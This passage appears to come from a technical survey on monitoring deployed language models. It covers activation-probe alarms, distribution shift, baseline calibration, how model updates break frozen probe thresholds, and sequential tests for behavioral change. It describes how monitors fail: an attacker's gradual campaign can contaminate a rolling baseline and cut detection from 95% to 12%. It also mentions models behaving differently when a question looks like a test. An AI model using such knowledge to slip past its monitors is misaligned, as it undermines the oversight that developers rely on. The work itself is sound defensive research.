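Correlation between scores can make a global rule that sums them unreliable. If 100 scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their sum is about 50 times what it would be if they were independent, so a rule with a threshold set for independent streams would raise false alarms constantly. Halme and Koivunen note that a developer can often transform the scores to remove the correlation first, but this requires an accurate estimate of how the scores vary together. Otherwise, the developer has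 to set the threshold using past traffic with the correlations intact.

Adding up e-detectors is safer when the streams may be dependent. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that raising a global alarm when the total reaches K/α still gives an ARL of at least 1/α. This alarm is raised no later than e-d-BH flags its first stream, because r streams with at least K/(αr) each add up to at least K/α. But the rule adds evidence across streams instead of multiplying it, so it gains much less than Mei's sum when many independent streams change slightly.

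Dependence between streams also affects which method to use to identify the streams that changed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works with p-values that are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that the e-value version controls the FDR under any dependence, without a correction. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested e-d-BH on 100 streams, 20 of which changed, with a correlation of 0.5 and occasional extreme values. The observed FDR stayed well below 5%.

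But the FDR is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors are spread across many lists or concentrated in a few. If all the probes respond to the same noise, an FDR of 5% could mean that 19 lists in 20 are entirely correct and the other is entirely false. A correct list can also overstate how many separate changes occurred, since one new kind of request may move 20 related probes, and each counts as a true discovery under e-d-BH.

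The guarantee for dependent streams also requires each e-detector to remain valid given the past of all the streams, not just its own. Suppose one probe scores prompts as they arrive and another scores the same sessions when they end, hours later. High prompt scores then predict high session scores, so a limit that holds given only past session scores may fail given past prompt scores as well. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) identifies this problem with running a separate e-process for each hypothesis and combining the results. A simple remedy is to wait until each session ends and then update all the streams together. If sessions in different windows are independent, the guarantee then holds even when probes are correlated within a window.

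Monitoring many streams also requires more baseline data, because each certified limit adds a chance of error. To have 95% confidence in 100 limits at once, the developer needs 99.95% confidence in each. With 10,000 benign requests and a 1% limit, this raises the certified threshold from the 84th-highest score to about the 69th-highest, and the true rate above it is typically about 0.7%. If a change doubles that rate to 1.4%, the earlier bet on a rise from 1% to 2% tends to lose, so the monitor will probably miss the change. A developer with limited baseline data may detect more with ten monitors than with 100.

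## When the users change and the model does not

A change alarm is evidence that the scores have shifted, but the cause may be harmless. On a growing service, the most common harmless cause is probably a change in who uses it.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X be a request, including any documents the model reads with it, and let Y be the outcome the monitor should predict, such as whether the request is harmful. In a covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y given X stays the same. In a concept shift, the probability of Y given X changes.

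A covariate shift happens if, for example, a security company buys a thousand accounts and the service gets more questions about malware, but any particular question is as likely to be harmful as before. If someone publishes a flaw in a popular web server, the result is a concept shift, because a routine question about how to check which version a server runs becomes more likely to come from an attacker.

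As long as the developer doesn't change the model or the probe, a given request has the same distribution of scores. The score stream can therefore shift only when the mix of requests changes, so it can reveal a covariate shift but not a pure concept shift. If the same questions about web servers keep arriving in the same proportions, the scores look normal even though more of the questions are harmful. To detect this, the developer has to find out the true outcome of some requests.

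### A worked example with two groups

Suppose that general users' requests have an average score of 0.2 and security researchers' requests have an average score of 0.6. Researchers ask about exploits all day, so a cyber-misuse probe gives them higher scores even when they do nothing wrong. If they send 5% of requests, the overall mean is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.22.

If their share rises to 15%, the overall mean becomes

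0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.26.

Neither group has changed its behavior. But if the service handles 1,000 independent requests an hour and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the hourly mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0055. The rise of 0.04 is about seven times that, so CUSUM would raise an alarm within about an hour.

A real probe's false-positive rate can differ this much between groups. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, but at the same threshold it flagged 5.73% of a set of benign cybersecurity requests. The first figure counts whole sessions and the second counts single requests. But if these were the false-positive rates of the two groups above, the overall flag rate would rise from 0.82% to 1.34% with no misuse.

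### Stratifying and reweighting

The developer can remove this shift by stratifying, or tracking each group in its own stream. The two streams stay at 0.2 and 0.6 even when the groups' shares change.

To keep a single stream, the developer can reweight the scores. Each request's score is multiplied by its user group's old share of requests divided by the group's new share, which is 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for general users and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for researchers. The weighted mean is then 0.22 again.

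Stratifying detects a change within one group better than reweighting does. If every researcher's score rose by 0.1, the researchers' hourly mean would rise by about eight standard deviations, but the reweighted mean would rise by only about one.

Statisticians more often reweight the baseline to match current traffic. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, gives the ideal weight as the density ratio,

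w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

In the example, this ratio is 3 for researchers and 0.89 for general users, and the reweighted baseline has a mean of 0.26, which matches current traffic. When the developer has no group labels, a classifier can estimate the ratio. The classifier is trained to tell new requests from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a request probability p of being new, the request's estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

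Either correction also hides that the researchers' share has tripled, which could be the first sign of trouble if attackers have been registering as researchers. The developer should therefore monitor the shares as well as the scores.

### Where the correction fails

Reweighting can't represent a group that is missing from the baseline. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) formally states the condition that any input that can occur now must also have been possible in the calibration data. If hospital staff start using a service for the first time, no weighting of old traffic can show what scores are normal for them.

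A very rare group is almost as bad. Suppose a group grows from 0.1% of traffic to 10%. Each of its baseline requests then gets a weight of 100. A baseline of 10,000 requests contains only ten from this group, and the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 925 requests.

If the weights are wrong, reweighting leaves part of the shift uncorrected. For example, if the developer estimates the researchers' new share at 10% when it is actually 15%, the reweighted baseline has a mean of 0.24, and the remaining gap of 0.02 is still three to four standard deviations of the hourly mean. Choi notes that the estimate may be noisy, the classifier may rely on irrelevant details of the data, and a correction that once worked may fail as the population changes.

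Choi proposes checking the weights on incoming requests, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. The developer names some properties that matter, such as the share of requests in each language, and sets a tolerance for each. The procedure then tracks a range of plausible values for each property in current traffic, and confirms the weights once every range lies within its tolerance of the reweighted baseline. If the weights are out of tolerance on any named property, the probability that the procedure ever confirms them is at most a level set in advance, but this guarantee doesn't cover properties the developer didn't name.

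Reweighting the baseline activation scores can also correct too much. With a frozen model, the distribution of scores depends only on which requests arrive. If the weights captured every difference between old and new requests, the reweighted baseline would match current scores even during an attack. The developer should therefore base the weights on a few characteristics that are allowed to change, such as language or type of customer, and not on the full text or activations.

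The premise that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged is also hard to check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) says it typically cannot be verified without explicit testing. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes such a test for a developer who has a small labelled sample of new data. The test compares the prediction errors on the new sample with the reweighted errors on the old data. A clear difference means that the weights are wrong or that a concept shift has occurred. Agreement rules out neither problem, because some concept shifts leave the distribution of errors the same.

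### How badly thresholds carry over

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how well alarm thresholds last on about a million user messages from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models. Each week, Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts whose queries are unusually alike, using embeddings of the messages rather than activations. Khilar set the thresholds on early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, but they fired in 12% of later normal weeks. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and the traffic as a whole had drifted away from the fixed reference.

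The common shortcut of building artificial normal weeks by drawing accounts at random from past data also failed, because ordinary users act together. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send one template from several accounts. Random draws break up these groups, so the artificial weeks vary less than real ones and the threshold comes out too low. Averages of probe scores have the same problem. If requests arrive in batches of 20 with identical scores, the standard deviation of the hourly mean is about 4.5 times what it would be if the requests were shuffled.

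Khilar got better results by using whole past weeks. The method computes the same statistic for each past week as for the current one, comparing that week's traffic with traffic from the four weeks before it. It bases the threshold on the highest of these values. Using whole weeks keeps the groups intact, and the moving reference adjusts to slow drift.

It restored the intended false-alarm rate in windows of 100 accounts but not of 500. When Khilar used each week's whole population, one detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and the others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. On 17 later weeks not used in the design, the three main detectors raised false alarms 1.8% to 1.9% of the time, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the nominal rate.

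These rates are imprecise because windows from the same week are not independent. Khilar points out that a detector with no false alarms in 960 windows from 24 weeks could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 12%.

Thresholds can also fail on the first day if the calibration data come from the wrong population. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming to flag 5% of benign prompts. They then measured false alarms on benign prompts from real users in two collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. One detector was a linear activation probe. The last two columns give the probe's average detection rate over 12 attack families, with the Dolly threshold and with a new one set on ToxicChat.

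| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe flagged two to five times as many benign prompts as intended. Recalibrating the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 2.8% and 5.0%, but the probe then missed many more attacks. Much of its detection under the old threshold had therefore come from flagging too many prompts overall.

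Across five detectors and four models, thresholds calibrated on Dolly gave false alarm rates above the 5% target on WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the true rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. For MTK, one of the detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues also calibrated on equally small ToxicChat samples and got fewer false alarms, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe is that their benign training or reference examples included other Dolly prompts, which lowers the scores of the calibration prompts. Thresholds carried over better, though not perfectly, between the two collections of real users' prompts.

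### Rolling and fixed baselines

Khilar's results favor a rolling baseline, which the developer recomputes from recent traffic. The baseline adjusts to seasonal changes and growth, so the start of a school term or a steady rise in business customers doesn't set off the alarm every week. But it also adjusts to a slow harmful drift, which then doesn't set off the alarm either.

Suppose the mean score rises by 0.001 a week. A four-week rolling baseline is on average 2.5 weeks old, so current scores always exceed it by 0.0025, slightly less than half a standard deviation of the hourly mean in the earlier example. CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation subtracts half a standard deviation at every step, so its sum tends to fall and the drift can continue indefinitely without raising an alarm. With a fixed baseline, the gap would reach 0.052 after a year, more than nine standard deviations.

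The same drift would occur if the researchers' share grew by a quarter of a percentage point each week, from 5% to 18% over the year. A fixed baseline would then produce alarms just because sales to researchers had grown. The overall mean doesn't distinguish the two causes, but monitoring each group separately would.

An attacker can exploit a rolling baseline. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually during the eight calibration weeks, one detector's detection rate fell from 95% to 12%. A threshold for 1% false alarms is the 99th percentile of past values, so once the attacker's activity appears in more than 1% of the past windows, it in effect sets the threshold.

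A conformal test martingale can also become less sensitive to a change as shifted scores join its comparison set. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), this contamination is worst when the change comes early, while the set is still small.

A fixed comparison set avoids contamination but contains sampling error, and a betting test could profit from that error even if nothing had changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a method that deducts enough from every bet to cover the likely error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, one version of the deduction is 0.043 on a scale where ranks run from 0 to 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the bets then gain on average only when the shift is larger than about 0.15 standard deviations. With 10,000 reference scores, this limit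 falls to about 0.05. The paper's own contribution is a betting strategy that keeps money in reserve for late changes. In the paper's experiments, this strategy detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations.

Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the baseline alongside the rolling one, which seems right. The rolling baseline catches sudden changes, and the frozen copies catch slow changes that add up. The frozen copies will go out of date, but someone can decide to replace them after looking at what has changed.

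A developer can also decide in advance how far the population may move. Choi describes a test that raises an alarm only when incoming requests have moved beyond an acceptable region. In the example, the developer might accept a researchers' share of up to 20%, which implies an overall mean of up to 0.28, and investigate only above that level.

### How WATCH separates the two kinds of shift

WATCH, a system from Prinster and colleagues, adapts to mild covariate shifts and is designed to diagnose other shifts. It monitors a predictive model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and requires the true outcome Y for each case.

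1. Give each case a score v for how badly the model predicted it, for example the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome.
2. Compute a conformal p-value in which each case i counts with its own weight w_i, p = Σ w_i (1[v_i > v_new] + u · 1[v_i = v_new]). The weights add up to 1, and u is random as before. At first all the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary conformal p-value.
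3. Bet on these p-values with the main martingale.
4. Run a second martingale on the inputs alone, using how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours.
5. When the second martingale passes a set level, stop adding cases to the comparison set. From then on, a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones estimates the density ratio and updates the weights after each case.

The weights stop a familiar kind of case from looking strange just because it has become more common. Suppose a comparison set has 95 general users and five researchers, and the five have the largest errors. A new case with an error just below theirs has an unweighted p-value of about 0.05. If researchers now make up 15% of traffic, each of the five counts three times as much, and the weighted p-value is about 0.15. If the weights are right and there has been no concept shift, the p-values are uniform and the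 main martingale isn't expected to grow.

The two martingales together give the diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues illustrate it with sepsis.

| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift | More young adults, a group the training data cover well |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | Patients much older than those in the training data |
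| Low | High | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

If a concept shift came with a covariate shift, both martingales would rise, so the diagnosis would be wrong. The published flaw in a web server would probably be an example, because it would also lead more people to ask about server versions.

In the experiments, the weights prevented unnecessary alarms. Over 200 runs on medical spending data with a harmless shift after 500 cases, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm on average and the weighted one did not. On photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes in brightness, but it did when the corruption was severe.

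For concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a sequential test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which tracks the model's error rate directly. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the shift on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the other test. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods controlled the average run length instead. WATCH then took 102 to 156 cases, and the other test took 111 to 193. Ordinary conformal martingales detected the shifts as quickly as weighted ones, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms.

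In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) reimplemented WATCH and tested it on simulated streams. WATCH detected strong concept shifts within 34 to 51 observations, while Oda's own method took at least 500. But WATCH missed three of five weaker shifts, and on two of five streams with no change it raised false alarms at every threshold Oda tried. Oda attributes the false alarms to unstable weights. The sample is tiny and Oda was testing a competing method, but unstable weights are a plausible weakness in a method that estimates them as it runs.

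Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory. According to the original theorem, the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right, but a counterexample with three observations shows that this is false. The corrected version adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. They point out that this holds automatically in their experiments, where observations are independent. It would often fail on chat traffic, because users reword refused requests, so order matters.

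The larger obstacle for language models is that the true outcome, such as whether an answer was harmful, is seldom available. Liu and colleagues note that labels usually arrive late or not at all. Oda found that delaying the labels by 1,000 observations delayed the detection of concept shifts by exactly 1,000 but did not affect the detection of covariate shifts. If a model received 1,000 requests an hour and reviewers labelled a random 1% of them, WATCH would get ten labels an hour. A detection delay of 116 to 190 labelled cases would then last 12 to 19 hours, if the shift were as easy to detect as those in the experiments.

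Without labels, only the martingale on inputs can run, and it can't distinguish a mild shift from an extreme one. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests a way to investigate such an alarm with few labels. A classifier picks out the requests that look most typical of the new traffic, and reviewers label only those. If the monitor's classifications of them are mostly right, the shift is probably benign. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so it doesn't give the overall error rate.

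### Is an alarm about new users a false alarm?

Many researchers would call an alarm false if only the users had changed. *Failing Loudly* observes that distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* argues that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's performance falls too far below its level under normal conditions. This approach appeals to teams that have to investigate every alarm, because they will soon ignore a monitor that keeps raising alarms about new customers.

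But the distribution of scores had changed, which is what the monitor tests for. The average run length (ARL) covers only periods without any change. An hourly monitor with an ARL of 1,000 raises about nine alarms a year by chance. If the population also changes noticeably every month, that adds about 12 more. Raising the ARL to 10,000 cuts the chance alarms to about one a year but leaves nearly all of the other 12. To remove those, the developer has to change what the monitor treats as normal, by stratifying, reweighting or setting an acceptable range.

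A benign cause can also have bad effects. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small language models on one part of WildChat and tested them on another, in 192 combinations that differed in time, type of user or location. In each, a language model judged the answers against those of a second model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. MAUVE, a measure of how similar two sets of prompts are, was 0.96 for random samples of the same traffic.

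| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift and the losses grew together over time. But changing the type of user produced the smallest measured shift and almost the largest losses, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect on performance.

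The losses probably overstate the effect on a large service. A loss means only that the judge preferred the other answer, and a commercial model learns from far more varied data than these models did. Heavy users also tend to reuse the same template, so the second model may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. In the comparisons over time, the second model's training data also covered the earlier months, which may be why those results were closer.

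In the example based on Alfano and colleagues' figures, a harmless change in users causes the share of benign requests that are flagged to rise by more than half, so the single-item threshold may need recalibrating. It therefore seems better to record the alarm as a true one with a benign cause, separately from alarms about harm.

The cause still determines what the developer should do next. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy by up to 25.8 percentage points. After a covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

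## When the model changes and the monitor does not

A developer may fine-tune a model, compress it or replace it with a new release while keeping the old probe and threshold. The probe then scores activations from a different model than the one it was trained on, so its error rates can change even if the requests stay the same.

### How an update affects a frozen probe

The toy probe from the first section has weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4). If fine-tuning adds (1, 0, 0) to every activation, the score w·h rises by 0.8 for every token, harmful or benign. Harmful tokens outrank benign ones as often as before, so AUROC stays the same. But some benign tokens that used to score just below the threshold now score above it.

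An update can also bring harmful and benign activations closer together along the probe's direction. The two sets of scores then overlap more and AUROC falls. The probe has lost some of its ability to tell the two apart, and moving the threshold can't restore it.

The normal distribution shows how much damage a common shift can do. If benign scores are normal, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update raises all scores by 1.3 benign standard deviations. The share of benign prompts flagged is then

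1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) ≈ 15%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC doesn't change at all. If harmful scores have the same spread and a mean two standard deviations higher, AUROC is 0.92 both before and after, while detection rises from 37% to 83%.

A fall of 1.3 standard deviations in the mean is more dangerous because it is easier to overlook. The false-positive rate falls to about one in 7,000, and the detection rate falls to 5%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 20%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

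### Loss of ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often updates damage a probe's ranking. Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Some updates quantized the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Each of the 2,520 test cells is one combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed.

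| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for the probe for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations, and 7.9% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the models handle personal information, which may partly explain why the probe for it did worst.

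These percentages are less precise than the 2,520 cells suggest, because the fine-tuning results come from only eight training runs, four on each model, which Duan measured repeatedly with different probes and layers. The contrast with quantization is convincing because it holds on both models, but the 43% to 54% range is not an estimate of how often fine-tuning in general ruins a probe.

For the high-stakes probe, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the median detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 11.7 percentage points.

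The information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. That takes labelled data, but Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ as closely as possible to the old one.
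3. Apply the old probe to Ah′ instead of h′.

Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a cell as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC, but the recovery was often much greater. For personal information, the best AUROCs after realignment were 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

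How much a model's internal geometry changes is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that distillation rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.011. Developers therefore have to measure the probe's performance on the new model.

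### Same ranking, different false-positive rate

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probes, with the same thresholds, to the next public version of the model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the comparisons.

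| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Detection before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% / 68.1% | 0.920 / 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% / 57.0% | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1% / 42.7% | 0.909 / 0.913 |
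| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% / 36.5% | 0.978 / 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | × 1.05 | 82.9% / 83.7% | 0.986 / 0.986 |

In the Mistral-7B update, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, much as in the normal example. (The ratio in the table is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is an average of the ratios from many random splits.) AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other comparison had a larger change. At a nearby layer, the probe flagged 48% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 5%.

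Most of the failures came from updates that few services would make. Nine comparisons started from a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and used prompts without the usual chat formatting. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and only three had large changes. In two of those three, the formatting around the prompt also changed, and the false-positive rate did not double in either when Shire and Kim used only the last token's activations. In the third, Mistral-7B-Instruct, detection fell by half with no change in formatting. Routine releases can therefore break a threshold, but nine comparisons are too few to estimate how often they do.

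### Why the two papers disagree

None of the 18 comparisons shows a damaged probe by Duan's criteria. AUROC compares harmful and benign scores from the same model, so it doesn't change if both shift by the same amount. But that shift can change the false-positive rate at a threshold kept from the old model, which Duan did not measure.

The same thing happened when Shire and Kim used LoRA themselves, on Mistral-7B. After fine-tuning on safety data, false positives at the worst layer reached 10 to 21 times the target, compared with at most 1.6 times after fine-tuning on general instructions. The shortest run, 25 steps, caused the most damage. At the layer chosen for the probe, no run met Duan's criteria for damage.

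The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Duan's median fall in AUROC under LoRA was 0.037, and Shire and Kim's was about 0.009. Shire and Kim don't explain this gap, but the probes may account for some of it. Shire and Kim picked the best layer, averaged over all tokens and trained on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used six fixed layers, only the last token and fewer than 700 training prompts. A developer needs to check both AUROC and the false-positive rate, since a problem with one needs a different repair from a problem with the other.

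### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer who has kept the benign prompts used for calibration can use Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check to test the threshold without new labels.

1. Run the stored prompts through the updated model and score them with the old probe.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, μ0 and σ0, and after it, μ1 and σ1.
3. Estimate how much the false-positive rate at threshold T has changed, treating the scores as normal: G = [1 − Φ((T − μ1)/σ1)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ0)/σ0)].
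4. Raise a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose T is 2.33, and the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The estimated rate then rises from 1% to 4.8%, so the check raises a warning.

The check was tested on 156 combinations of update and layer, all from the group that mostly started with base models. The next table compares the check with three alternatives. A combination counts as damaged if the rate on separate benign prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half.

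| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC below Duan's limits | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises many unnecessary warnings because it responds to any change in the distribution, including small movements far below the threshold. Counting the stored prompts that exceed the threshold works about as well as the normal estimate and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The normal estimate might help at very low rates, where only one or two of the 1,000 stored prompts exceed the threshold, but the normal assumption is also least reliable there.

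If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold to the score that 1% of the stored prompts exceed on the new model. In the nine comparisons that mostly started from base models, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't preserve the old detection rate. On Mistral-7B, it lowered detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% measured before the update. Detection fell because most of the apparent gain after the update had come from flagging more prompts of every kind. For a certified 1% limit, the developer would again use the fifth-highest of 1,000 stored scores.

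The reset requires the stored prompts, not just their old scores, and the prompts must resemble the service's current benign traffic. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the update or the prompts.

Realigning the probe does not remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim tried realignment on 27 updates, including models they had fine-tuned themselves. With one kind of map, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 every time. A map limited to rotations and reflections failed in 13 of the 27. If an update has damaged the ranking, it makes sense to realign or retrain the probe before setting a new threshold.

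In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to make probes less dependent on one model by using coordinates relative to a set of anchor examples instead of raw activations. These probes kept more of their performance after model updates than standard probes did, but transfer between models sometimes failed even when the new model still contained the relevant information.

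### Separating the model from its users with fixed prompts

These checks are simple when the developer knows about an update. If the developer has only an alarm on live traffic, a fixed prompt set can help find the cause. The developer stores some prompts, along with any documents they refer to, and runs them through the deployed model at regular intervals. Because these inputs never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the model or the way the service runs it.

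| Scores on live traffic | Scores on fixed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Unchanged | The users changed, or the documents and tools they rely on |
| Shifted | Shifted | The model or its serving changed, and the users may have changed too |
| Unchanged | Shifted | The model or its serving changed in a way that current traffic doesn't reveal |

A test on fixed prompts is also more sensitive than one on live traffic, because it compares each prompt's scores before and after the change. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.02 was four standard deviations of the average over 1,000 live requests. If the difference between two runs of the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.01, the average difference over 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.001, and the same shift is 20 standard deviations. Scores on a prompt's own tokens can be this stable, but scores on sampled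 responses vary much more.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed that a fixed prompt set can be as small as a single letter. They sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 public endpoints, each serving one model, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even without an update, because a provider processes requests in batches and on different hardware. The researchers therefore compared averages from successive 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps.

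The method found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None of the providers contacted confirmed or described a change, so the numbers of false alarms and missed changes are unknown. In laboratory tests on altered models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. It cost about 14 cents a year, and the algebra questions cost $332. It could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less.

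A company that runs its own model can apply the same idea to activations, keeping the original results as a frozen baseline.

### What fixed prompts miss

A change may affect only inputs that the fixed prompts don't cover, such as one language, very long conversations or a rare trigger phrase. The internal states then shift on live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, and the developer wrongly suspects that users' inputs have changed. The same can happen if the service routes the fixed prompts differently from real requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider might switch to a lighter model at peak times or choose a model according to the query. The developer should therefore send the fixed prompts at different hours, to every region, and with the same system prompt and settings as real requests. A cache that returns stored results for repeated prompts would hide any change.

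A model can also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Real requests that the developer has permission to store may look less like tests than questions written for testing do.

If scores on the fixed prompts shift, the users' requests may have changed too, since a new release often attracts new customers. To separate the two effects, the developer can take a sample of requests from before the release and another from after it, and run both through the old and new versions of the model. Comparing the two samples on the same version shows how far the requests have changed, and comparing the two versions on the same sample shows the effect of the update.

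### Testing for a change in behavior

A shift in activations doesn't show whether the model now behaves differently. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) introduced a sequential test for this. The old and new models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates some behavior, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. If the two ratings are b and b′, the test multiplies its wealth by

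(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which ratings distinguish the models, and ε is the amount of change the developer will tolerate. When the wealth reaches 20, the test declares a change.

With ε = 0, this is a fair bet if the behavior is unchanged, because φ(b) and φ(b′) then have the same average. A change within the tolerance can raise the average of the numerator to at most 1 + ε, which is at most exp(ε). The wealth is therefore an e-process, and the chance of ever wrongly declaring a change is at most 5%. Suppose φ is 0.2 for a polite answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. Each prompt on which the old model is polite and the new one toxic multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so nine in a row trigger an alarm.

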